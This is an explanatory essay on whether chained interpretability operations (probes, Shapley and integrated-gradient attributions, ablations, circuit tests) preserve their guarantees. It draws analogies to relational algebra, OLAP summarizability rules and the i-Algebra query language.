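# When chained interpretability operations preserve or break their guarantees

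## What does each interpretability operation promise on its own?

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Researchers train small classifiers on the network's internal activity, divide the credit for an output among its possible causes, and switch off parts of the network to see what changes. Many of these operations come with a guarantee, meaning that their result has been proved or measured to have a certain property under stated conditions. Analyses usually chain several operations, however, and a guarantee that holds for one step may not hold after a later step uses its result.

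Suppose an analyst wants to know how a language model recognises toxic text. The analyst first trains a probe, a small classifier that uses the activity in one layer to classify text as "toxic" or "not toxic". Attribution then scores each of the model's attention heads by its contribution to the probe's output. The analyst ablates the ten highest-scoring heads, which means replacing their output with a neutral value, and the probe's output drops. The analyst averages the results over several hundred prompts and reports that the ten heads account for 70 percent of the model's toxicity detection.

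The numbers are invented, but researchers do run such chains. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) used a probe, then attribution, then ablation, then an average, with sparse features (patterns that a second network learns to pick out of the activations) instead of heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) started with attribution to heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and then ablated the selected heads together. Zeroing between 1 and 12 heads removed 65.5 to 91.6 percent of the effect under study, which was the model's response to the counts of two symbols in its prompt.

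### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every candidate for the next token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model computes these scores through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that became a standard test case, has twelve. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads add information from other positions, and components called MLPs transform the information already at a position. The final vector is therefore the sum of everything the components added, which the model rescales and converts into logits.

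To study a single decision, researchers often track a logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone the model has to name. The correct answer is Mary. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

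### Attribution

An attribution takes a model, an input and an output value, and returns a score for each input feature or internal component, saying how much that part contributed to the value. A contribution only makes sense against some alternative, so most methods need a baseline: a reference input or activation that stands for the feature or component being absent, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. Write $f(x)$ for the output on the input, $f(x')$ for the output at the baseline, and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$. Attribution completeness is the guarantee that

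$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this equation the closest thing the field has to a universal target.

One way to meet it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ have their real values and the rest sit at the baseline. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

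$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. In words: bring the features in one at a time, note how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that within the class of additive attributions only Shapley values combine three properties. The scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features do.

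Suppose a model returns the smaller of its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, and we calculate Shapley values for the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. If we change feature 1 from its baseline value to its input value first, the output stays at $\min(1, 0) = 0$, and changing feature 2 then raises it to 1. If we change feature 2 first, the output stays at 0 until we change feature 1, which raises it to 1. Each feature contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so both Shapley values average to ½. They sum to 1, which is the total change in output from the baseline.

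Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), reaches the same total by another route. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

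On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, the first input is always the smaller one, so the output never responds to the second. Integrated gradients therefore gives $(1, 0)$, while Shapley gives $(½, ½)$. Both satisfy attribution completeness, which fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is split between the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of the answers is somewhat subjective. Completeness also holds separately for each baseline, so the split can change with the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, where integrated gradients returns $(½, ½)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the baseline $(1,0)$.

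Attribution completeness does not guarantee that a score predicts what happens if the feature changes a little, which users often want to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, scores from any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing at such predictions. (Linear here means that when features do not interact, each gets the score it would get alone.) The theorem covers both methods above. A one-feature example, not from the paper, shows why completeness is not enough. Let $f(x) = x(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 1. The output is 0 at both points, so the only complete score is 0, yet a small increase in $x$ from the input lowers the output by about the same amount.

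Attribution scores for internal components can also add up to the model's output. Since the final residual stream is a sum, multiplying each component's share by the direction that separates two answer tokens, then dividing by the model's rescaling factor, gives scores that add up to the logit difference. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) did this for every head and MLP in Qwen3-4B, and the total matched the model's logit difference to within 0.045 on average. They call this an accounting identity and use it only to check their code. A head's score may not equal the effect of removing it, because removal also changes the rescaling factor and the input of every later layer. Li and colleagues prove a bound on that gap for their heads, but the proof assumes that a leftover term is small, which they note the additive residual stream does not guarantee.

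### Probes

A probe takes activations from one place in a model, together with labels for a concept, and returns a classifier. In the common linear case, the classifier is a direction $\theta$ in activation space, and its score for an activation $h$ is the product $\theta^\top h$. The probe's guarantee is its measured accuracy at recovering the label on held-out examples of the same kind. High accuracy shows that the information is present in that layer, but the model may never use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap among the main weaknesses of explaining a model after training.

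Palit and colleagues measured the gap in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, by tracing which sparse features fed a toxicity probe and which fed the next token for each prompt. Removing the features that served only the probe cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that served only the next token changed it every time and left the score at 101.8. Some features served both, and removing them lowered the score by 66 and changed the token in 38 percent of cases. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features that served only the probe changed the token in a quarter of cases.

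### Ablation

An ablation takes a component and a set of prompts, replaces the component's activation, and returns the change in output. The replacement value distinguishes the types, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out as follows:

- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another prompt, drawn at random.
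- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a paired prompt that keeps most of the text and alters what the task depends on.
- Optimal ablation, their own proposal, uses the constant that harms the model's performance least.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) give a clear example of the counterfactual type in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. They prompted Gemma-2 (9B) with sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3, and the model learned to add the extra one with 86 percent accuracy. They then replaced the outputs of six heads, identified in an earlier tracing step, with those from a prompt of ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered task fell to 0 and the model went back to correct addition. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

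An ablation guarantees only a fact about the altered model, namely how much its output changes on the chosen prompts under the chosen replacement. Treating that change as a measure of the component's importance requires a further inference. Li and Janson separate two causes of damage. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive contradictory signals. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing as far as a constant replacement can. On the Mary-and-John task, ablating the median component of GPT-2 small this way did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zeroing. By their argument, spoofing accounts for all of the difference, so about nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect on this task would be an artefact.

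### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example was a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending along with a plausible explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They argued that any explanation approximates the model and loses information, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They called for a graded notion of faithfulness but left its definition to others.

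Madsen and colleagues, a team at Guide Labs, offer one. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement. Before anyone intervenes, the scores imply a predicted change $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ in the output logit; the intervention then produces an observed change $\Delta\ell$; and for every intervention in the family

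$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi.$$

The second condition is validity, which means that training must have prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create. They trained their own model, Steerling-8B, on text with masked tokens, so its training covers missing tokens. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for an attention head fixed at zero, and many published ablations would fail this condition. The agreement condition can be checked on any model and provides the grading that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

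The product $x_1 x_2$ shows how much the inequality depends on the family, though neither paper makes this calculation. At the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the scores are ½ and ½. If both features are reset to the baseline, the predicted fall in output is 1, which matches the actual fall. If only one feature is reset, the predicted fall is ½, but the output still falls by 1. The error of ½ comes from an interaction effect, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate ones. In these terms, attribution completeness is agreement with zero tolerance for a single intervention, which resets all features at once.

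### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task, and their tests became standard. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(X)$ the average logit difference after ablating everything outside $X$. Circuit faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. For their circuit, this difference was 0.46 and $F(M)$ was 3.56, so the circuit alone kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

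Redundancy can defeat this test. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. Each alone is perfectly faithful, and an account that names only one has missed half the mechanism. Circuit completeness therefore requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when the same parts of the circuit are removed from both: for every subset $K$ of $C$,

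$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. GPT-2 small turned out to have redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. Those backups went into the circuit, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search aimed at finding bad subsets reached a difference of 3.09, nearly the model's entire margin.

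Later papers use "completeness" for a weaker test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the circuit and reports, as a ratio, how much performance the rest of the model keeps relative to ablating everything, with 0 as the ideal. In the terms above, this tests only the case $K = C$. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a similar quantity, called "kill", because faithfulness measures how much a circuit can support but not how much the intact model depends on it. Both versions of circuit completeness are unrelated to attribution completeness, despite the shared name.

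All of these measures depend on the choice of ablation, which can determine whether a circuit looks useful or worthless. Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads at the final position of the prompt and replaced the rest with averages over ordinary text. The margin for the right answer fell from 1.13 to −0.79, about the same as when they kept a random set of heads (−0.83) or no heads (−0.82). They then drew the replacements from prompts with the same pair of answer labels and kept a slightly larger set of 79 heads. This time the circuit lost 0.47 of the margin, about half the 0.98 lost with a random set.

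### Closed and preserved

Whenever an operation uses the result of an earlier one, we have to ask whether it can accept that result and whether the guarantee still holds afterwards.

The first concerns form. A set of operations is closed when the result of each is a valid input to the others, as with relational database queries, which take tables and return tables. In the toxicity chain, each step returns a valid input for the next. A probe returns a score, attribution explains that score with a ranked list of heads, and ablation removes those heads and returns numbers that can be averaged. But the set is not closed, because an average is not a valid input to ablation.

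The second question is whether a chain preserves a guarantee, meaning that the guarantee holds for the chain's result whenever it holds for each step. The report's sentence about 70 percent of toxicity detection depends on the guarantee being preserved, which doesn't follow from each result fitting into the next operation.

Rounding shows that operations can be chained without preserving their guarantees. A number rounded to the nearest whole number is guaranteed to lie within half a unit of its true value. Whole numbers are closed under addition, so rounded numbers always add up to a whole number, but that sum may be more than half a unit from the true total. For example, 1.4 and 1.4 each round to 1, giving a sum of 2, which is 0.8 below the true total of 2.8. The sum of $n$ rounded numbers is only guaranteed to lie within $n/2$ of the true total, which allows an error of 50 for a hundred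 numbers. Adding first and rounding once at the end keeps the half-unit guarantee for any number of figures.

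## What do databases guarantee about chained queries and repeated totals?

Relational databases keep data in tables, and computer scientists worked out in 1970 how to make queries on those tables closed. Working out when a total of subtotals is correct took much longer, and researchers were still publishing rules for it in 2021. In *Controlling the Correctness of Aggregation Operations During Sessions of Interactive Analytic Queries*, Simon, Amann and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with a small table of cities. Populations are in thousands, and two of the cities belong to no state.

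| Country | State | City | Year | Population | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | California | Dublin | 2017 | 61 | 3.1 |
| USA | California | Dublin | 2018 | 63 | 3.0 |
| USA | California | Palo Alto | 2017 | 67 | 2.1 |
| USA | California | Palo Alto | 2018 | 66 | 2.0 |
| USA | California | San Jose | 2018 | 1,028 | 2.2 |
| USA | Ohio | Dublin | 2018 | 44 | 3.7 |
| USA | – | Washington D.C. | 2018 | 672 | 6.2 |
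| Ireland | – | Dublin | 2018 | 1,348 | 6.71 |

### Relational algebra

The idea of treating a table as a relation, meaning a set of distinct rows that all have the same columns, comes from Codd (1970), in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*. Relational algebra is the collection of operations on relations that grew out of his paper. Three of them do most of the work:

- Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition. Selecting the year 2018 from the table of cities leaves six rows.
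- Projection keeps some of the columns and removes any duplicate rows that result. Projecting the table onto state and country leaves four rows: California, Ohio, and two without a state, one for the USA and one for Ireland.
- A natural join combines two tables by matching the rows that agree on the columns they share. Joining the cities to a list of countries and their currencies would add a currency to every row.

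Because the result of every query is also a table, queries can nest. For example, a request for the states with data from 2018 is a selection inside a projection.

The user of a database describes the table they want, and the system chooses the order of the steps. It can do so because of equivalence laws, which state that two differently ordered queries return the same table whatever data the original tables hold. Write $\sigma_p(R)$ for the rows of $R$ that meet condition $p$, and $R \bowtie S$ for the natural join of $R$ and $S$. Then

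$$\sigma_p(\sigma_q(R)) = \sigma_q(\sigma_p(R)),$$

$$(R \bowtie S) \bowtie T = R \bowtie (S \bowtie T),$$

$$\sigma_p(R \bowtie S) = \sigma_p(R) \bowtie S \quad \text{if } p \text{ uses only columns of } R.$$

The last law saves work by letting the system filter before it joins. If $R$ has a million rows and only a hundred meet the selection condition, the system can join a hundred rows instead of a million. The law holds only under its attached condition, and other laws have similar restrictions. For instance, a selection cannot move outside a projection that drops a column the selection needs.

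These laws hold only because every operator has one exact definition. Codd required each operation to yield a unique relation from its inputs, and he excluded joins in general because they do not. In his example, one table lists the parts each supplier makes, and another lists the parts each project uses. Supplier 1 makes part 1, and supplier 2 makes both parts. Project 1 uses both parts, and project 2 uses part 1. Codd counted as a join any table of suppliers, parts and projects from which projection recovers both original tables. The natural join, which lists every combination consistent with both tables, has five rows. A three-row table also qualifies: supplier 1 sends part 1 to project 2, and supplier 2 sends both parts to project 1. If "join" could mean either result, the two sides of an equation might refer to different tables, and no law about joins would be guaranteed to hold.

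A small change to an operation's definition can break a law. A left outer join keeps every row of the left-hand table and leaves blanks where the right-hand table has no match. Suppose a sales table lists four American cities that had stores in 2018 (Dublin in California, San Jose, Dublin in Ohio, and Washington), and an analyst wants the populations of those with more than 500,000 people. With a natural join, filtering the populations before or after the join gives the same two cities, San Jose and Washington. With a left outer join, filtering afterwards still gives those two, but filtering the population table first gives all four, with blank populations for both Dublins.

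Equivalence laws preserve a query's answer, but they don't ensure that a user interprets it correctly. Codd warned of a "connection trap", in which a user follows links from a supplier to its parts and from those parts to the projects that use them, and concludes that the supplier serves all those projects. In his example, the links connect both suppliers to both projects, but if the three-row table is the true record of shipments, each supplier serves only one project. The query correctly returned every project that uses a part the supplier provides, but some of those projects get the part from the other supplier.

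### Totals and the data cube

Codd's operations filter and recombine rows but don't compute totals. Business analysts mostly want totals, and want to keep changing the level of detail. This interactive analysis is called online analytical processing (OLAP). Its tables have dimensions, such as city and year, that describe what a row is about, and measures, such as population, that hold the quantities. An aggregate query groups the rows by some of the dimensions and applies a function, such as a sum, to a measure within each group. Rolling up means moving to coarser groups, and drilling down means moving to finer ones. i-Algebra, a query language for interpreting neural networks, borrows the term "drilling down".

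*Data Cube* (Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 1997) explains roll-up with car sales. In 1994 Chevrolet sold 50 black cars and 40 white ones, and in 1995 it sold 85 and 115. Rolling up over colour gives 90 for 1994 and 200 for 1995, and rolling up over year then gives 290. Rolling up over year first gives 135 black cars and 155 white ones, and the total is still 290.

The data cube operator computes all such groupings in one query. With $N$ dimensions there are $2^N$ groupings, since each dimension is either kept or collapsed. Six dimensions would otherwise take 64 separate grouping queries. The word ALL marks a collapsed dimension, so the row "Chevrolet, 1994, ALL" holds the subtotal 90. Two models, two years and two colours give 8 rows of basic data and $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ rows in the cube, since ALL adds a third value to each dimension.

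Gray and colleagues stressed that cubes are relations, so a cube can be the input of a further query. This makes the operator closed, but it also lets a later query count the same sales more than once. The roll-up table for Chevrolet has seven rows: four basic figures, two yearly subtotals and the grand total. Summing its sales column is legal but returns 870, three times the actual total, because each car is counted once at every level. Simon and colleagues leave subtotal rows out of their aggregate queries to make those queries easier to chain.

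Even without that mistake, some functions cannot be reapplied to their own results. Gray and colleagues sort functions into three classes by what must be kept from each group. Suppose one dealer sells 1, 2 and 6 cars in three months, and another, open for only one month, sells 11.

- A function is distributive if the group results alone are enough to compute the overall result. The sum is distributive: the dealers' totals are 9 and 11, and $9 + 11 = 20$. So are the minimum, the maximum and the count, although counts have to be combined by adding them, not by counting again.
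- A function is algebraic if a summary of fixed size for each group is enough. The dealers' monthly means are 3 and 11, which average to 7, but the true mean is $20/4 = 5$. Keeping a sum and a count for each dealer solves the problem, because $(9, 3)$ and $(11, 1)$ add up to $(20, 4)$.
- A function is holistic if no summary of fixed size is enough. The dealers' medians are 2 and 11, with a midpoint of 6.5, but the median of all four months is 4.

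Storing a few more figures for each dealer is not enough to compute the overall median. If the first dealer had sold 0, 2 and 7 cars instead, its count, sum and median would still be 3, 9 and 2, but the overall median would rise to 4.5. Gray and colleagues knew of no more efficient method for holistic functions, such as the median, than computing every cell of the cube from the original data.

Sums, means and medians all produce a column of numbers, so a table's format does not show whether its figures can be totalled again. An analyst who has only the dealers' means cannot write a query that recovers the correct overall mean.

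### When subtotals give the right total

Researchers on statistical databases introduced the term summarizability for the property that a total computed from subtotals equals the total computed from the original data. In the notation of Simon and colleagues, let $T$ be the original table, and let $T_1$ be the table that results from applying a function $F$ to column $A$ within the groups defined by a set of columns $Z_1$. Column $A$ is summarizable if some function $G$ satisfies

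$$\text{Agg}_{T_1}\bigl(G(F(A)) \mid Z_2\bigr) = \text{Agg}_{T}\bigl(F(A) \mid Z_2\bigr)$$

for every coarser grouping $Z_2 \subset Z_1$. The left side combines the subtotals. The right side ignores them and goes back to the original rows. In the terms of interpretability chains, summarizability is a guarantee that the second aggregation preserves.

Lenz and Shoshani set out three necessary conditions for it in 1997:

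1. The groups are disjoint, so that no item belongs to two of them.
2. The groups have coverage, so that every item belongs to some group and none is missing.
3. The function suits both the measure and the dimension being collapsed.

Time periods can violate disjointness. Gray and colleagues point out that days fit into weeks, but some weeks fall partly in two years, so adding weekly totals does not always give the correct yearly total.

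A filter that seems harmless can break coverage. Simon and colleagues have a second table, of store sales, in which the American stores sold $74.4 million of goods in 2018. They imagine a user who tries to exclude European stores by keeping only the rows that name a state. The filter also removes the two stores in Washington, whose rows name no state, and the American total falls to $30.7 million. A user could not detect the loss from the filtered table alone. Checking coverage requires a list of what should be there, and Simon and colleagues note that Lenz and Shoshani did not make clear where such a list comes from.

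For the third condition, Lenz and Shoshani distinguish three types of measure. A flow, such as sales, accumulates over a period and can be summed along any dimension. A stock, such as population, is a level at one moment. Populations can be added across cities but not across years, so adding Palo Alto's 67,000 people in 2017 to its 66,000 in 2018 gives a meaningless total. A value per unit, such as a price or a rate, cannot be summed, and a plain average can mislead. California's three unemployment rates for 2018 average 2.4 percent, but San Jose has almost nine-tenths of the people and a rate of 2.2 percent, so the combined rate should be closer to 2.2 percent.

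*A Formal Framework of Aggregation* (Lenz and Thalheim, 2009) states that the aggregation operators of SQL, the standard database query language, assume disjointness and coverage. It adds that a naive user does not know about the side effects.

The main example in Simon and colleagues' paper concerns disjointness. An analyst counts the distinct city names in each state and gets 3 for California, 1 for Ohio and 1 for the American city without a state. The analyst then sums these counts by country and gets 5 for the USA. But the original table has four distinct American city names: Dublin, Palo Alto, San Jose and Washington. The sum counted Dublin twice because it occurs in both California and Ohio. The sum also differs from the number of American rows, which is 7. If the first query had counted rows, it would have returned 5, 1 and 1, which add up to the correct total of 7.

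The two American Dublins are different places, so 5 happens to be the right number of cities, a complication the paper does not discuss. But 5 is still the wrong answer to the analyst's query, which counted names. A product table in the same paper avoids this coincidence. The brand Zora has only one product, a T-shirt it sells in both 2017 and 2018. Counting distinct products per year and adding the counts gives 2 instead of 1.

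### What a join does to a total

Summarizability in its original sense covers successive aggregations. Real analyses also filter and join tables between aggregations, and Simon and colleagues show how a join can make a previously valid total invalid.

In the paper's example, an analyst wants a table of store sales and population for American states in 2018. The analyst first totals sales by city, which leaves only the four cities with stores. A left outer join then adds each city's population, and a final query sums both columns by state. California's sales come to 29.5 million dollars, which is correct. Its population comes to 1,091 thousand instead of the 1,157 thousand in the original table's three Californian cities, because Palo Alto has no store and the join dropped its 66 thousand people. (The paper prints 1,089 thousand instead of 1,091 thousand because it uses Dublin's 2017 population.)

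The analyst has to sum both tables by state before joining them. Summing only the populations first keeps Palo Alto in the total but counts California's population twice. The sales table still has one row for each city, so the join attaches California's 1,157 thousand to both Dublin and San Jose, and summing by state then gives 2,314 thousand.

| Order of the steps | California's population (thousands) |
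|---|---|
| Join the cities, then sum by state | 1,091 |
| Sum population by state, join to city sales, then sum again | 2,314 |
| Sum both tables by state, then join | 1,157 |

A selection can often move past a join without changing the answer, but this sum cannot. The equivalence laws of relational algebra don't cover this swap, so a query optimiser would never make it, but the analyst makes it by hand when choosing which step to do first.

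### Tracking which totals remain valid

Niemi, Niinimäki and colleagues noted in *Detecting summarizability in OLAP* (2014) that commercial systems could not automatically identify potential problems with summaries. Simon and colleagues propose attaching the information needed to detect such problems to the tables and updating it after every query.

The analysis starts with a label called an aggregable property. For a column $A$, the property $\text{agg}_A(F, X)$ means that function $F$ may aggregate $A$ along any of the dimensions in the set $X$. Aggregating along a dimension collapses it, so a valid query must keep every dimension outside $X$ as a grouping column.

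For each measure, the designer of a table specifies the smallest set of dimensions that determines its value, and lists forbidden dimensions, along which aggregation would be meaningless. Software then adds any dimensions that those in the set determine, as a store's identity determines its city. Removing the forbidden dimensions from this extended set leaves $X$. For example, a city's population depends on city, state, country and year, and the designer forbids summing over years, so the population's label permits sums along city, state and country.

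The permitted functions depend on the type of column. Ordinary numbers allow all six common functions: sum, average, count, distinct count, minimum and maximum. Text allows only the two counts. Averages and other statistical results, such as unemployment rates, allow the counts, the minimum and the maximum. So once a query has computed an average, the system will not let a later query average it again.

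Propagation rules then compute the labels of each query's result from the labels of its inputs. They enforce a standard that generalises summarizability to any kind of query. Groups may disappear from the result, but any that remain must have the same total as in the original table.

Filtering removes the dimensions used in the filter's condition from the permitted set. If an analyst keeps only American sales from 2018, later sums must still group by country and year. Within each such group, the filter kept either every row or none, so any remaining total is correct. The same rule prevents the mistake with Washington. Filtering on state removes state from the permitted set, so the system blocks totals by country, which would combine sales across states.

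After an aggregation, the label depends on the function. For a sum, any previously permitted dimension that still exists remains permitted, so an analyst can add state populations to get a national one. A distinct count can be summed along a dimension only if the counted item, together with the remaining dimensions, determines the value of that dimension. The name "Dublin" and the country "USA" do not determine a state, so the system will not sum the city counts over states. Each brand in the product table belongs to one country, so summing along country is safe as long as brand and year remain.

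A join requires two checks. The first compares the two tables within each country and year. If the sales table has only some of the American cities for 2018, a sum of population may not collapse any column used for the join. In the store example those columns include city, state and country, so population can no longer be summed along any dimension. A sales table with no Irish cities at all would do no harm, because no Irish total would appear in the result. The second check is whether a row can match several rows of the other table. If it can, the join may duplicate values, and only distinct count, minimum and maximum remain available, because they ignore duplicates. This rules out the sum that gave California 2,314 thousand people.

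When a query breaks a rule, the system rejects it and shows which dimensions the user may collapse. The user then goes back to an earlier table where the total is still valid. For future work, Simon and colleagues suggest running the query and labeling the result instead of rejecting it. For example, the figure of 1,091 thousand is correct if it is labeled as the population of the Californian cities with stores.

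The proofs show that totals which pass the rules are correct if the labels are. If the designer doesn't forbid sums over years, the default settings allow them and give Palo Alto an incorrect population of 133,000. The rules also don't cover units, so a user could add Ireland's 7.8 million euros of sales to American sales in dollars. The paper leaves that problem to other methods.

The rules can also block a correct calculation. Chevrolet's average sales per colour were 45 in 1994 and 100 in 1995. Those two figures average to 72.5, which is the true overall mean because both years have the same number of colours. The system would still block this calculation because the only information it has is that the column contains averages.

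An ordinary database has none of these labels. It checks that the columns exist and that their types fit the functions. The queries that led to 5 cities, 1,091 thousand people and 870 cars all pass these checks. The tables used in the last query lack the facts that expose the errors, such as Palo Alto's lack of a store. Totals of attributions can be wrong in the same way, even when every query in the chain is legal.

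## Has anyone built a query algebra for interpretability, and is it closed?

*i-Algebra* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) defines five operators for explaining a neural network's decisions and an SQL-like language for combining them. Most tools at the time produced one fixed map of the important features. *i-Algebra* was designed to let analysts ask follow-up questions, such as which features would matter if part of an image were missing. Users can nest the operators, but the set is not closed. Each operator explains a model's output on some input and returns a map of scores, and only one of the five can sensibly take such a map as input. Closed languages with theorems about chained queries do exist, but they come from formal logic and so far cover simpler networks than language models.

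### The five operators

The identity operator is an ordinary attribution. Zhang and colleagues implement it with Shapley values, though they allow other methods. Let $\phi(x; x', f)$ be the map of scores for model $f$ at input $x$ with baseline $x'$, and let $x_S$ be the input with the features in $S$ at their real values and the rest at the baseline. As before, the score of feature $i$ is a weighted average of the differences $f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)$ over all sets $S$ of other features. The full list of operators, with a second input $y$ for the last two, is:

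- Identity, `select * from f(x)`, returns $\phi(x; x', f)$.
- Projection, `select * from f(x) where w`, zooms in on a window $w$, such as a rectangle of an image. It holds everything outside the window at the baseline, computes Shapley values for the features inside, and gives all others a score of zero. The notation is $\Pi_w(x)$.
- Selection, `select l from f(x)`, explains an earlier stage of the network. It cuts the network off after layer $l$, trains a new linear output layer on top, and explains the resulting model $f_l$. So $\sigma_l(x) = \phi(x; x', f_l)$.
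- Join, `select * from f(x) join (select * from f(y))`, is meant to show the important features that two inputs of the same class share. It takes a weighted average of their maps: $x \bowtie y = \varepsilon\,\phi(x; x', f) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\phi(y; x', f)$.
- Anti-join, which uses the keywords `left join`, is meant to show what distinguishes two inputs of different classes. It uses each input as the other's baseline and returns two maps: $x \diamond y = \bigl(\phi(x; y, f),\ \phi(y; x, f)\bigr)$.

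i-Algebra's keywords can confuse anyone who knows SQL. In SQL, `select` lists columns (relational projection) and `where` filters rows (relational selection), but i-Algebra reverses these pairings. Its projection also computes new scores, while a relational projection leaves the values it keeps unchanged.

### How the queries nest

Nesting in i-Algebra usually works differently from nesting in a database. The query `select l from f(x) where w` combines selection with projection, written $\Pi_w(\sigma_l(x))$. Taken literally, this notation passes a map of scores to the projection operator. A computer could run that, because a map has one number for each feature, just as an input does, but the result would be meaningless. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$, the map is $(½, ½)$. Using that map as an input gives scores of ⅛ and ⅛, which explain the model's output at $(½,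 ½)$ instead of at the analyst's input, $(1,1)$.

The intended result is a single map that uses the cut-off network as its model and the window as its set of features. Nesting combines the operators' settings but not their results.

Zhang and colleagues give three rules for combining operators. Selection and projection must commute, so that $\Pi_w \sigma_l(x) = \sigma_l \Pi_w(x)$. A nested selection $\sigma_l \sigma_{l'}(x)$ is defined only if $l \le l'$, and it then explains layer $l$. Mixing join with anti-join is undefined. They stipulate these rules without proving them, but the Shapley formulas suggest why each one makes sense:

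- Selection changes the model and projection changes the set of features, so their order makes no difference. This assumes that the new output layer learned from whole images. If an analyst retrained it on images with everything outside the window blanked out, the order would matter.
- A network that ends after layer 2 has no layer 4 at which to cut it again.
- Join needs a single map from each side, and anti-join returns two.

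The same reasoning gives a rule for nested projections, which the paper does not discuss: $\Pi_w \Pi_{w'}(x) = \Pi_{w \cap w'}(x)$. Features outside $w'$ are already at the baseline, so adding them to a coalition changes nothing. They score zero and do not affect the other features' Shapley values. The order of two windows therefore doesn't matter, as with two filters in a database.

Join is the only operator that can work on results, since an average of two maps is another map. But the outcome depends on how nested joins are grouped. Suppose a feature scores 0, 0 and 1 on three inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is ½. Joining the first two inputs and then the third gives ½, while joining the last two and then the first gives ¼. The plain average is ⅓. This is the problem of averaging averages again, and it means that i-Algebra's join, unlike a natural join, is not associative.

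Although the syntax of anti-join resembles SQL, a system can't evaluate it by running the inner query first and passing on the result. The formula needs $y$ itself as a baseline, but the inner query, `select * from f(y)`, appears to return the map of $y$, which does not contain enough information to recover $y$. Zhang and colleagues also propose a triple anti-join, $x_1 \diamond x_2 \diamond x_3$, which compares each input with the other two, although their formula takes only one baseline at a time.

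### What each operator's scores add up to

Attribution completeness holds for identity, since the scores are Shapley values. The paper does not check the other operators, but their totals follow from the formulas:

| Operator | Total of the scores |
|---|---|
| Identity | $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Projection | $f(x_w) - f(x')$ |
| Selection | $f_l(x) - f_l(x')$ |
| Join | $\varepsilon f(x) + (1-\varepsilon) f(y) - f(x')$ |
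| Anti-join | $f(x) - f(y)$ for one map, $f(y) - f(x)$ for the other |

Every map satisfies some version of the equation, but only the first accounts for the original model's output on the original input. The following examples are also not from the paper.

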